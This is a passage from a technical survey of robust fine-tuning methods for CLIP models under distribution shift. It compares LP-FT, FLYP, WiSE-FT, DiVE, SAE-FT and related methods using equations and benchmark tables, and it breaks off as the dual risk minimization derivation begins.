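$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how poorly the initial layer $v_0$ aligns with the correct one, $v_\star$, while $\epsilon$ bounds the error of the pre-trained features, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$. The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest singular value of the second-moment matrix of the shifted inputs, and it is positive if those inputs cover every direction. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the directions that the pre-trained features use and the directions missing from the training data. The bound holds throughout training,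 so stopping early does not avoid the problem.

The result depends on good features, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative and the bound trivial. It also depends on a shift large enough that the shifted data contain directions the training data do not cover. Under similar conditions, Kumar and colleagues show that a linear probe has a lower error than fine-tuning on shifted data when the features are good enough. On ID data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can adjust them.

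### Training the classification layer first

If a poor initial classification layer causes the distortion, starting fine-tuning with a good one should prevent it. LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) first trains the classification layer with the encoder frozen, then updates both. In the example above, the first stage reaches $v = 2$ with no error, so the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version of this result only for perfect pre-trained features, where linear probing alone would do just as well. For imperfect features, the evidence for LP-FT is experimental.

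They tested it on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP ViT-B/16 for the ImageNet variants and ResNet-50 networks pre-trained in several ways for the rest.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

When Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, fine-tuning rose only to 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 for the linear probe. Fine-tuning did better when the theory's conditions did not hold, as the theory predicts. With a weaker encoder, it scored 71 percent OOD on a task of recognising 17 kinds of animal, compared with 66 for the linear probe. It also beat the linear probe by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the training data. CLIP's pretrained features are less suited to images from new camera traps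 and later satellite images, which may explain why full fine-tuning of CLIP beats a linear probe on them.

Measurements inside the networks support the theory less strongly. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11 percent, whereas in the linear model features in unseen directions do not move at all. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001, so it preserves the features better, but these figures don't show that uneven movement is what hurts fine-tuning.

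For CLIP, the class texts already supply a reasonable classification layer. Goyal and colleagues started full fine-tuning from this layer, while Kumar and colleagues started from a random one. Both reached about 81.5 percent on ImageNet. On the four variants that both papers used (all but ObjectNet), average accuracy was 55.3 percent with the text-based start and 48.1 percent with the random start, compared with 59.5 percent for zero-shot CLIP. The 7-point difference between the two starts is what the theory predicts, but it may not come entirely from the starting layer, because the papers also used different batch sizes and learning rates. The text-based start still lost about 4 points relative to zero-shot CLIP, and this loss is harder to attribute to a random layer because that run didn't use one.

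*Lipsum-FT* (2024) raises a more direct objection. It fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and paintings of the same classes. LP-FT made the features move less, but on average the features moved about as much on ordinary test data as on shifted data. Starting from the text-based layer also gave better average accuracy under shift than LP-FT did. Goyal and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where LP-FT scored 60.5 percent OOD and fine-tuning from the text-based layer scored 54.8. Different training settings probably explain the disagreement. LP-FT's advantage over starting from the text-based layer is therefore less certain than its advantage over starting from a random one.

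Large weights in the classification layer, as well as good initial predictions, may explain why LP-FT changes features so little. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that these weights grow considerably during linear probing. Its analysis, which approximates the network by a linear function of its weights, shows that larger classification-layer weights reduce the change in features during fine-tuning.

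### The average loss rewards any predictive feature

Real training data contain spurious cues, unlike the linear model, in which the same features give the correct answer everywhere. Empirical risk minimization has no way to exclude these cues. According to Li and colleagues, it favours the most predictive features, which are not necessarily the most robust.

The gradient of the loss shows how this works. Let $w_k$ be the weights that the classification layer uses for class $k$, and $f(x_i)$ the features of image $i$. Training changes the weights in the direction

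$$-\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial w_k}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-\hat p(k\mid x_i)\big)\,f(x_i),$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_i=k]$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose one feature is 1 in snowy pictures and 0 in all others. If 90 percent of the snowy training pictures show skis, and the model gives *skis* an average probability of 80 percent in those pictures, the weight of snow for *skis* goes up. It stops rising only when the average prediction matches the 90 percent. The same rule applies to a feature for upturned tips, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the two.

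Fine-tuning can add weight to the snow even when the skis are clearly visible. If the model gives *skis* a probability of 0.95 from the shape alone, the loss is still 0.05, and adding weight to the snow lowers it further in most of the training pictures. In full fine-tuning, gradients also pass through these weights to the encoder, which can make its features respond more strongly to snow.

The linear probe's encoder never changes, so feature distortion cannot explain its loss of accuracy. After training on ImageNet, the probe still scored 1.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on average over the variants, and 6.9 points below on ImageNet-R. The new layer must have given weight to properties of ImageNet photographs that do not carry over to paintings and sculptures. These properties could include texture and colour as well as backgrounds. The result fits the finding by Dreyer and colleagues that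 co-occurring objects mislead a linear classifier on CLIP's features more easily than they mislead classification by text.

### FLYP: fine-tuning with the contrastive loss

Goyal and colleagues propose fine-tuning without a separate classification layer. Their method, FLYP (finetune like you pretrain), turns the labelled images into image-text pairs and continues CLIP's pre-training on them.

1. Draw a batch of $N$ labelled images (512 for ImageNet, 256 for the other datasets).
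2. For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, pick at random a text $t_i$ that names the class, such as "a photo of a small [class name]".
3. Compute the affinities of all images with all texts, and update both encoders to lower the contrastive loss.

In the notation used for pre-training, and up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FLYP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{A_\theta(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{A_\theta(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{A_\theta(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{A_\theta(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

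After training, the model classifies images the same way a zero-shot classifier does, but with the updated encoders. The text encoder therefore acts as the classification layer during both training and inference.

The table compares the methods' percentage accuracy on ImageNet and its variants. The figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ by up to 0.2 points from its summary (81.8 ID and 60.5 OOD for LP-FT, 82.6 and 60.2 for FLYP).

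| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 46.4 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
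| Average of the five variants | 58.7 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

Both remedies bring average accuracy under shift above the zero-shot level, but both remain below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. FLYP is more accurate than LP-FT on ImageNet and about equal on average under shift. When each method also uses WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, FLYP leads by 0.8 points on ImageNet and by 1.4 points under shift.

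The gains over full fine-tuning under shift are smaller where CLIP starts out weak. On new camera traps, full fine-tuning scored 35.0, LP-FT 34.7 and FLYP 35.6 (confidence interval ±1.2). FLYP's advantage was clearer in-distribution, where it scored 52.2 against 48.1 for full fine-tuning. On the satellite images, worst-region accuracy was 39.2 percent for full fine-tuning, 40.4 percent for LP-FT and 41.3 percent for FLYP.

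### Why FLYP works

Goyal and colleagues changed one part of FLYP at a time to find the source of its gains. The table shows the effect of each change, in points. PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with and without tumours, has no OOD test in this comparison.

| Change to FLYP | Dataset | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss | iWildCam | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Text encoder frozen | iWildCam | −2.5 | −1.3 |
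| Cross-entropy added with equal weight | iWildCam | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Half the batch size | ImageNet | about 0 | −1.0 |
| One text template instead of 80 | ImageNet | 0 | 0 |
| No contrast with texts of the image's own class | PatchCamelyon | −1.3 | |

The cross-entropy version in the first row still updates both encoders and uses the text embeddings as the classification layer, but it scores lower, so these two features do not account for the whole gain from FLYP. Replacing the loss or freezing the text encoder also reduced performance on ImageNet. The OOD changes on iWildCam are too close to the width of the confidence interval to support firm conclusions, so the evidence there is mainly about ID performance.

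Goyal and colleagues conclude that the gains seem to come from matching the pre-training process exactly, but they leave the reason as an open question. A batch often contains several images of one class, and the loss then pushes each image away from texts that describe it correctly. Their most striking evidence, in the last row of the table, is that removing the loss terms that do this lowered accuracy, even though it should have helped.

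A little algebra makes the result less surprising. If each class has a single text and class $k$ occurs $n_k$ times in the batch, the image half of the loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_k n_k e^{s_k/\tau}}=-\log\frac{n_y e^{s_y/\tau}}{\sum_k n_k e^{s_k/\tau}}+\log n_y .$$

The last term does not depend on the model. The rest is ordinary cross-entropy with each class weighted by its frequency in the batch, so the apparent conflict does no harm in this half of the loss. PatchCamelyon has two classes with one text each, so a batch of 256 contains about 128 images of each class. Removing the repeated texts of the correct class leaves one correct text against about 128 wrong ones. Accuracy may have fallen because of this imbalance rather than because the loss no longer matched pre-training.

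The same formula may partly explain FLYP's success on iWildCam. During training, the counts $n_k$ already account for about a third of the pictures being empty, so the affinities don't have to favour *empty* as much. The model does not use the counts when it classifies new pictures. This should help with rare species and so raise macro F1. It would not explain the gains on ImageNet, where the classes are of similar size. The text half of the loss, which compares images with each other and has no counterpart in cross-entropy, may matter more there. The experiments do not separate these effects.

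FLYP does not match pre-training exactly either. Its batches are far smaller than CLIP's 32,768 pairs, and its texts are templates instead of captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that applies the idea to adversarial attacks, suggests that cross-entropy may harm the image encoder by aligning many images with a single text. But FLYP also aligns many images with a single text when it uses one template, and its accuracy on ImageNet was no lower with one template than with 80.

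### What the remedies leave open

Neither LP-FT nor FLYP specifies which features the model should keep. LP-FT protects all the pre-trained features, which is appropriate in the linear model because they are all useful there. But CLIP's features also represent snow, and the first stage of LP-FT weights snow by how well it predicts the training labels. FLYP starts with a text embedding for *skis* that may already be close to the embeddings of snowy pictures, and its loss rewards any feature that helps match the training pictures with that text. If nearly all the training pictures of skis contain snow, both methods can preserve or strengthen the association. Li and colleagues criticize most robust fine-tuning methods for aiming to preserve pre-trained features largely without distinguishing among them.

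## Methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to the original

Many robust fine-tuning methods add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which the ordinary training loss lacks, or move the model part of the way back after training. Some keep the weights close to the original, some keep the outputs close, and others preserve the positions of embeddings relative to one another. All of them depend on the original model working well on the images in question, which is true of CLIP on the ImageNet variants but much less so on camera-trap pictures.

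### Keeping the weights close

L2-SP adds the squared distance between the new and the old weights to the loss. Xuhong Li, Yves Grandvalet and Franck Davoine proposed it for convolutional networks before CLIP existed. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the model minimises

$$L(\theta)=\hat R(\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 ,$$

and a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the original. The penalty counts all weights equally, although a small change to one weight can alter the predictions more than a large change to another.

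WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) needs no penalty. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way to get weights $\theta_1$, then averaged them with the original weights:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The zero-shot model uses the embeddings of the class texts as its classification layer, so that layer can be averaged too. Averaging produces a single model that runs as fast as either of the two.

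Wortsman and colleagues had noticed that small changes in the training settings could greatly change accuracy under shift, and that they could not tell which settings were best from accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution. For instance, a higher learning rate raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy but could greatly reduce accuracy on shifted data. Averaging makes the choice of settings less critical, but it adds another setting, $\alpha$. They recommend 0.5 when the user knows nothing about the shift, because that value was close to the best in most of their experiments.

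The averaged model can be more accurate than both the original and the fine-tuned model. In Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an average accuracy of 58.4 percent on the five ImageNet variants before fine-tuning, 53.7 percent after it, and 60.6 percent with averaged weights. Averaging also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself, from the fine-tuned model's 81.3 percent to 82.5 percent. The averaged model was still about 2.5 points below zero-shot CLIP on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

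Weight averaging also works on a more recent model. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned a SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Its mean accuracy on the variants other than ObjectNet fell from 71.8 to 60.5 percent, and averaging the weights raised it to 72.8.

The gain is easiest to understand when fine-tuning changes only the classification layer. The scores are then linear in the weights, so averaging the two models' weights gives the same result as averaging their scores. The table uses invented numbers for an example with two classes, and shows how far the correct class's score is ahead of the other's.

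| Picture | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch of skis | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Photograph of an unusual pair of skis | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Each model gets one picture wrong, but the average gets both right. Averaging works if the models make different mistakes and are less confident when they are wrong. Experiments by Wortsman and colleagues with linear classifiers also suggest that such complementary predictions are the main reason for the gain.

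Averaging weights is not guaranteed to work when fine-tuning changes the whole network. The average of two unrelated networks is usually no better than a network with random weights. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why this happens.

Averaging all the weights of the two models also keeps the embeddings closer to the original model's than averaging the embeddings directly. Morelli and colleagues measured the similarity with centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of embeddings differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. The fine-tuned model scored 0.40 against the original. Averaging the two models' embeddings raised the score to 0.67, and averaging their weights raised it to 0.83.

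Learned projection limits how far the weights may move during training. In its simplest form, projection checks the distance from the original after each update and, if it exceeds a limit $\gamma$, pulls the weights back to that limit:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta_0+\min\!\left(1,\frac{\gamma}{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}\right)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Projecting only once, at the end of training, would be WiSE-FT with $\alpha=\gamma/\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert$. The trainable projected gradient method (TPGM; Tian and colleagues) learns the limits, so the user does not have to set them. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how far fine-tuning on ImageNet moved the weights of CLIP ViT-B/32, as a fraction of their original size. The distance was 0.38 for full fine-tuning, 0.11 for TPGM and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. Averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ would give 0.19, so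 the WiSE-FT model must have been made with a smaller coefficient or a different fine-tuned model.

### A different mixture for each picture

One objection to WiSE-FT is that it uses the same mixing coefficient for every picture. Zhu and colleagues found that a mixture of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP had its best ImageNet accuracy at $\alpha=0.5$ and its best average accuracy on the variants at $\alpha=0.3$. Using 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points from its best, while using 0.5 lowered average accuracy on the variants by 1.6 points. A user who doesn't know which kind of picture will come next can't avoid both losses with a fixed coefficient.

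Their method, variance reduction fine-tuning, keeps both models and chooses the mixture separately for each picture.

1. Collect the training pictures that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model does not, and store their embeddings from the fine-tuned model. This is the zero-shot failure set.
2. For a new picture $x$, compute the distance $d(x)$ from its embedding to the $k$-th nearest member of the set, where $k$ is 0.1 percent of the set's size.
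3. Mix the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model more weight when $d(x)$ is small:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\omega(x)\,\hat p_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-\omega(x)\big)\,\hat p_{\text{zs}}(y\mid x),\qquad \omega(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d(x)-a)/b}} .$$

With Zhu and colleagues' illustrative values, $a=1.5$ and $b=0.6$, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.84 for a picture at distance 0.5 and 0.46 for one at distance 1.6. The closest test pictures mostly showed fine-grained animal classes, such as newts, which fine-tuning teaches CLIP to tell apart. The most distant included tattoos, cartoons and sketches, on which the zero-shot model performs better.

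The theoretical argument treats each model's predicted probability as the true probability plus a random error. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the mixture's error is

$$V(\omega)=\omega^2V_{\text{ft}}+(1-\omega)^2V_{\text{zs}},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad \omega=\frac{V_{\text{zs}}}{V_{\text{zs}}+V_{\text{ft}}} .$$

For example, if the zero-shot error has variance 4 and the fine-tuned error has variance 1, the best weight on the fine-tuned model is 0.8, and the mixture has variance 0.8, lower than either model alone. The best weight therefore depends on how reliable each model is on a given picture. The support for using distance to estimate that reliability is empirical. In the tests, the fine-tuned model's advantage shrank steadily as the distance grew.

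Independent errors are a strong assumption for two models when one started as a copy of the other. If their errors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, an equal mixture only reduces the variance to $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of either model. When both models wrongly rely on snow to predict skis, they make the same error, and no choice of mixture weights will remove it.

For ViT-B/16, the method scored 82.3 percent on ImageNet and 61.8 percent on the variants. A fixed mixture of the probabilities, with the coefficient chosen on ImageNet, scored 82.2 and 60.2 percent. The 1.6-point gain on the variants is about what the fixed mixture lost by using a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.3, so the method roughly combines the best ImageNet accuracy of one coefficient with the best accuracy on the variants of the other. This answers the objection well, especially since Zhu and colleagues chose all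 settings using only ImageNet validation data. The method also did better than switching models according to whether a picture looked unfamiliar, which reached at most 58.4 percent on the variants. However, every picture has to go through two models.

### Keeping the outputs close

Distance between weights is an indirect measure of what matters to the user, which is how the model responds to a picture. Output methods compare the responses themselves. Lipsum-FT compares affinities to random texts. It draws $M$ texts $t_1,\dots,t_M$ that need not have anything to do with the task, and adds the penalty

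$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(g_0(t_i)^\top f_\theta(x)-g_0(t_i)^\top f_0(x)\Big)^2
=\frac12\,\Delta^\top\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_0(t_i)\,g_0(t_i)^\top\Big)\Delta ,$$

where $g_0$ and $f_0$ are the original encoders and $\Delta=f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)$ is the change in the image embedding. The right-hand side shows that the penalty is large when an embedding moves in directions that text embeddings occupy. Movement in directions that no text uses is free.

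CaRot takes its reference outputs from a running average of the model's own weights. This reference moves away from the original model during training, so CaRot allows more change than methods with a fixed reference. It trains both encoders with FLYP's contrastive loss and adds a term that spreads the image features over more directions, which lowers a theoretical bound on the error under shift.

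In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan and colleagues argue that a penalty should measure the distance between the two models as functions. The squared distance between functions $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ is the average squared difference between their outputs over some distribution of inputs:

$$\lVert f_\theta-f_0\rVert^2=\mathbb E_x\big[\,|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)|^2\,\big].$$

Ideally, $x$ would come from the shifted data, but these are unavailable during training. Yuan and colleagues use a standard tool, RandAugment, to make a randomly altered copy $\tilde x_i$ of each training picture $x_i$, for example by rotating it or changing its colours. Each training step then lowers

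$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_0(\tilde x_i)\big|^2+\lambda_2\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labels. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the outputs for altered pictures close to those of the original model. The $\lambda_2$ term makes the model's prediction stable when a picture changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The model can learn something new from this term, but with $\lambda_2=0$ the method only preserves what the original model did.

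On ImageNet, each term alone improved on full fine-tuning, the closeness term helped more than the stability term, and the two together did best. Yuan and colleagues tested four CLIP image encoders of different sizes and types. With all four, their method beat full fine-tuning on ImageNet and beat the zero-shot model under distribution shift, while earlier penalties did both with only some of the encoders.

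They also changed the original model by small random steps, measuring step size in different ways, and found that steps of a fixed size in function space did the least harm. This is weaker support than it seems, because a small step in function space is almost by definition one that changes the predictions little.

The altered pictures only partly substitute for a real shift. Rotating or recolouring a picture of skis on a slope leaves the snow in place. The closeness term then rewards the fine-tuned model for matching the original's response to a snowy picture, and the stability term compares two versions that both contain snow, so neither term trains the model to rely on the skis alone.

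### Keeping the geometry of the embeddings

A penalty can also leave individual embeddings free to move as long as their positions relative to one another stay the same. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, call their method DiVE. It tracks how far fine-tuning has moved each image embedding and each text embedding:

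$$u(x)=f_\theta(x)-f_0(x),\qquad v(t)=g_\theta(t)-g_0(t).$$

If these difference vectors are all equal, every embedding has made the same move, and the distance between any two of them is unchanged.

DiVE measures the difference vectors on a reference set, three million captioned web pictures called CC3M, which is separate from the task data. Each training step draws one batch of task pictures for FLYP's contrastive loss and one batch of $B$ reference pairs $(x_j,t_j)$. It first updates a running average of the difference vectors,

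$$m\ \leftarrow\ \beta m+(1-\beta)\,\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{u(x_j)+v(t_j)}{2},\qquad \beta=0.99,$$

and then lowers

$$L=L_{\text{FLYP}}+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big(\lVert u(x_j)-m\rVert^2+\lVert v(t_j)-m\rVert^2+\lVert u(x_j)-v(t_j)\rVert^2\Big),\qquad \lambda=1000 .$$

The two terms with $m$ preserve the shape of the whole collection. The last term makes each picture and its caption move together, which keeps them matched.

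The constraint would prevent nearly all learning if it held exactly for the task data too. Suppose that all the embeddings moved by $m$. The lead of class $a$ over class $b$ would be

$$\big(f_0(x)+m\big)^\top\big(g_0(t_a)-g_0(t_b)\big)=f_0(x)^\top\big(g_0(t_a)-g_0(t_b)\big)+m^\top\big(g_0(t_a)-g_0(t_b)\big).$$

The second term is the same for every picture, so fine-tuning could only shift the model's preference between classes equally on all of them. DiVE can learn more than this because it applies the penalty to the reference data rather than the task pictures, and because a penalty allows small violations.

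In practice the shared move is also tiny. Suzuki and colleagues report difference vectors with an average length of 0.0001 to 0.001, for embeddings of length one, so the reference embeddings stay almost where they were. This makes it harder to explain why DiVE outperformed SnD, which pushes the difference vectors of images toward zero. On the five ImageNet variants, DiVE scored 63.2 percent and SnD 60.7. Suzuki and colleagues think DiVE does better because it allows the shared move. Their SnD runs also used a much smaller penalty weight and did not apply the penalty to texts, but a larger weight severely lowered ImageNet accuracy, and applying the penalty to texts as well did not help. These checks support their explanation, but they do not show how such small moves could make the difference.

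DiVE preserves CLIP's abilities on other tasks unusually well. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet, then tested them without further training on ten other datasets, including flowers, food and cars. Average accuracy was 66.0 percent for the original ViT-B/16, 35.7 percent after full fine-tuning, 49.5 percent with FLYP and 63.7 percent with DiVE. Reducing DiVE's reference set from three million pictures to 8,000 lowered its score on the ImageNet variants from 63.2 to 60.6 percent. DiVE needed 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP, and each pass over the data took 64 percent longer.

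SAE-FT, the method of Morelli and colleagues, restricts which features may change. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's image embeddings. For ViT-B/16 it describes each picture with 16 active components out of 2,048. Let $s^0$ and $s$ be the strengths of the $p$ components before and during fine-tuning, $\Delta r$ the change in the embedding, and $W$ the matrix that turns components back into an embedding. The penalty is

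$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W(s-s^0)\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\frac1p\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k| .$$

The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes changes that the components cannot express, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes activating components that were inactive in the original model. The $\lambda_2$ term does not penalize changes in the strength of components that were already active. In one example, the original model labelled a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, the component for pirate ships was stronger than the one for schooners, and the model labelled the image correctly. On average, 78 percent of the components active in the original model stayed active with SAE-FT, compared with 43 percent with WiSE-FT and 19 percent with full fine-tuning.

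Keeping more components hardly improved accuracy on the ImageNet variants. A plain penalty on the squared change of the embedding, $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$, preserved only 67 percent of the components but scored 64.5 percent on four variants, against 64.6 for SAE-FT. The main advantage of SAE-FT on these variants is that a user can see what has changed. SAE-FT also depends on the design of the autoencoder. Using 32 active components instead of 16, with the other settings unchanged, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5 to 72.0 percent.

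### Comparing the methods on ImageNet

The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the average accuracy on V2, R, A and Sketch, the four ImageNet variants that all three papers used. Zero-shot CLIP averages 59.5 percent on them.

| Results from | Method | ImageNet | Four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.5 |
| | WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 61.9 |
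| | Variance reduction | 82.3 | 63.0 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 55.3 |
| | DiVE | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Morelli and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| | WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| | CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 |
| | Penalty on embedding change | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| | SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

WiSE-FT alone varies by 2.5 points between two of the papers, and full fine-tuning by more than 4 points across the three. Training settings and the choice of $\alpha$ probably account for much of this. A lead of a point between methods from different papers therefore means little. (Suzuki and colleagues name LAION-400M as their model's training data, but their zero-shot scores match those of OpenAI's model. The score for CaRot is the average of the four published accuracies, which is slightly lower than the 63.7 that Morelli and colleagues print.)

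All the methods in the table recover the accuracy that full fine-tuning loses under shift and score a few points above the zero-shot model. WiSE-FT does this with one line of arithmetic after training, which makes it a strong baseline for the more elaborate methods. Combining methods helps little. Averaging DiVE's weights with the original model's raised its score on the five variants from 63.2 to 63.5 percent, and *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that adding WiSE-FT to its own method may fail to improve both ID and shifted accuracy.

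### When the original model is a poor guide

Staying close to the original also preserves its spurious cues. In the earlier example, snow added 0.03 to zero-shot CLIP's lead for *skis* over *ladder*. Suppose training a new classification layer on pictures from ski resorts raises snow's contribution to 0.05. Averaging the layers with $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.04, which is better than the fine-tuned model but worse than the original. Averaging weakens a cue that only one model uses, but it cannot bring a shared cue's contribution below the lower of the two models' values.

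The other methods have the same limitation. A penalty on changes in outputs or embeddings is lowest when the fine-tuned model responds to snow exactly as the original did. SAE-FT restricts reliance on snow even less. It penalizes new components, but the original model's snow component is already active in a snowy picture, so fine-tuning may strengthen it without incurring that penalty.

Tasks on which zero-shot CLIP is weak provide an indirect test, because they show what closeness costs when the original model has little to offer. Morelli and colleagues give these scores for ViT-B/16, with macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for FMoW:

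| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, ID | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α (0.8 and 0.9) | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 | 51.9 | 26.8 |
| Penalty on embedding change | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
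| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

On the iWildCam camera-trap pictures, WiSE-FT appears to do worse than full fine-tuning even with the best coefficient. That comparison is unreliable because Morelli and colleagues took the scores for full fine-tuning from another paper. If both rows used the same fine-tuned model, the best coefficient would be 1, not 0.8. The two WiSE-FT rows are easier to compare with each other. Lowering the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.5, which moves the model closer to the original, reduced the score by 6.2 points on the familiar cameras and 2.3 on the new ones. On the satellite images, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the score by 7.7 points ID and 1.8 in the worst region.

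Wortsman and colleagues had found the opposite with a larger model, CLIP ViT-L/14 at a higher image resolution. With $\alpha=0.5$, WiSE-FT beat full fine-tuning by 6.2 points on new cameras and 3.5 points on the shifted satellite images, and lost at most 0.3 points in-distribution. Averaging with a weak zero-shot model is therefore not always harmful. The recommended value of 0.5 is still risky on such tasks, but a user can check it with little computation by trying several coefficients on validation data.

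Methods that leave more room for learning the task do better on the camera-trap pictures. DiVE, which holds only its reference pictures in place, had a macro F1 of 37.2 on new cameras in tests by Suzuki and colleagues, compared with 35.0 for full fine-tuning and 35.6 for FLYP. SAE-FT, which lets the model change the strength of existing features, scored 38.1, while the plain penalty on embedding change scored 34.7. These leads are modest because macro F1 is noisy, and SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. CaRot's low scores are harder to attribute to staying close to the original, since its reference point moves with the model. Its ID accuracy on the satellite images was 51.9 percent, almost 17 points below full fine-tuning, which suggests that it had not learned the task properly, perhaps because its settings did not suit that dataset.

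## The dual risk minimization objective

Methods that keep a fine-tuned model close to the original preserve both its useful features and its spurious cues. Dual risk minimization (DRM) adds a second loss meant to preserve only the core features. Li and colleagues derive this loss from the constrained problem of performing as well as possible on the training distribution without performing too badly on any other. Some steps in the derivation are better justified than others.

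### A cap on the worst domain's risk

Let $R_s(\theta)$ be the risk in the training domain $s$, $\mathcal D$ the set of all possible domains of the task, and $r$ the highest risk that the user will accept in any of them. The starting problem is

$$\min_\theta R_s(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad R_d(\theta)\le r\ \text{ for every } d\in\mathcal D .$$

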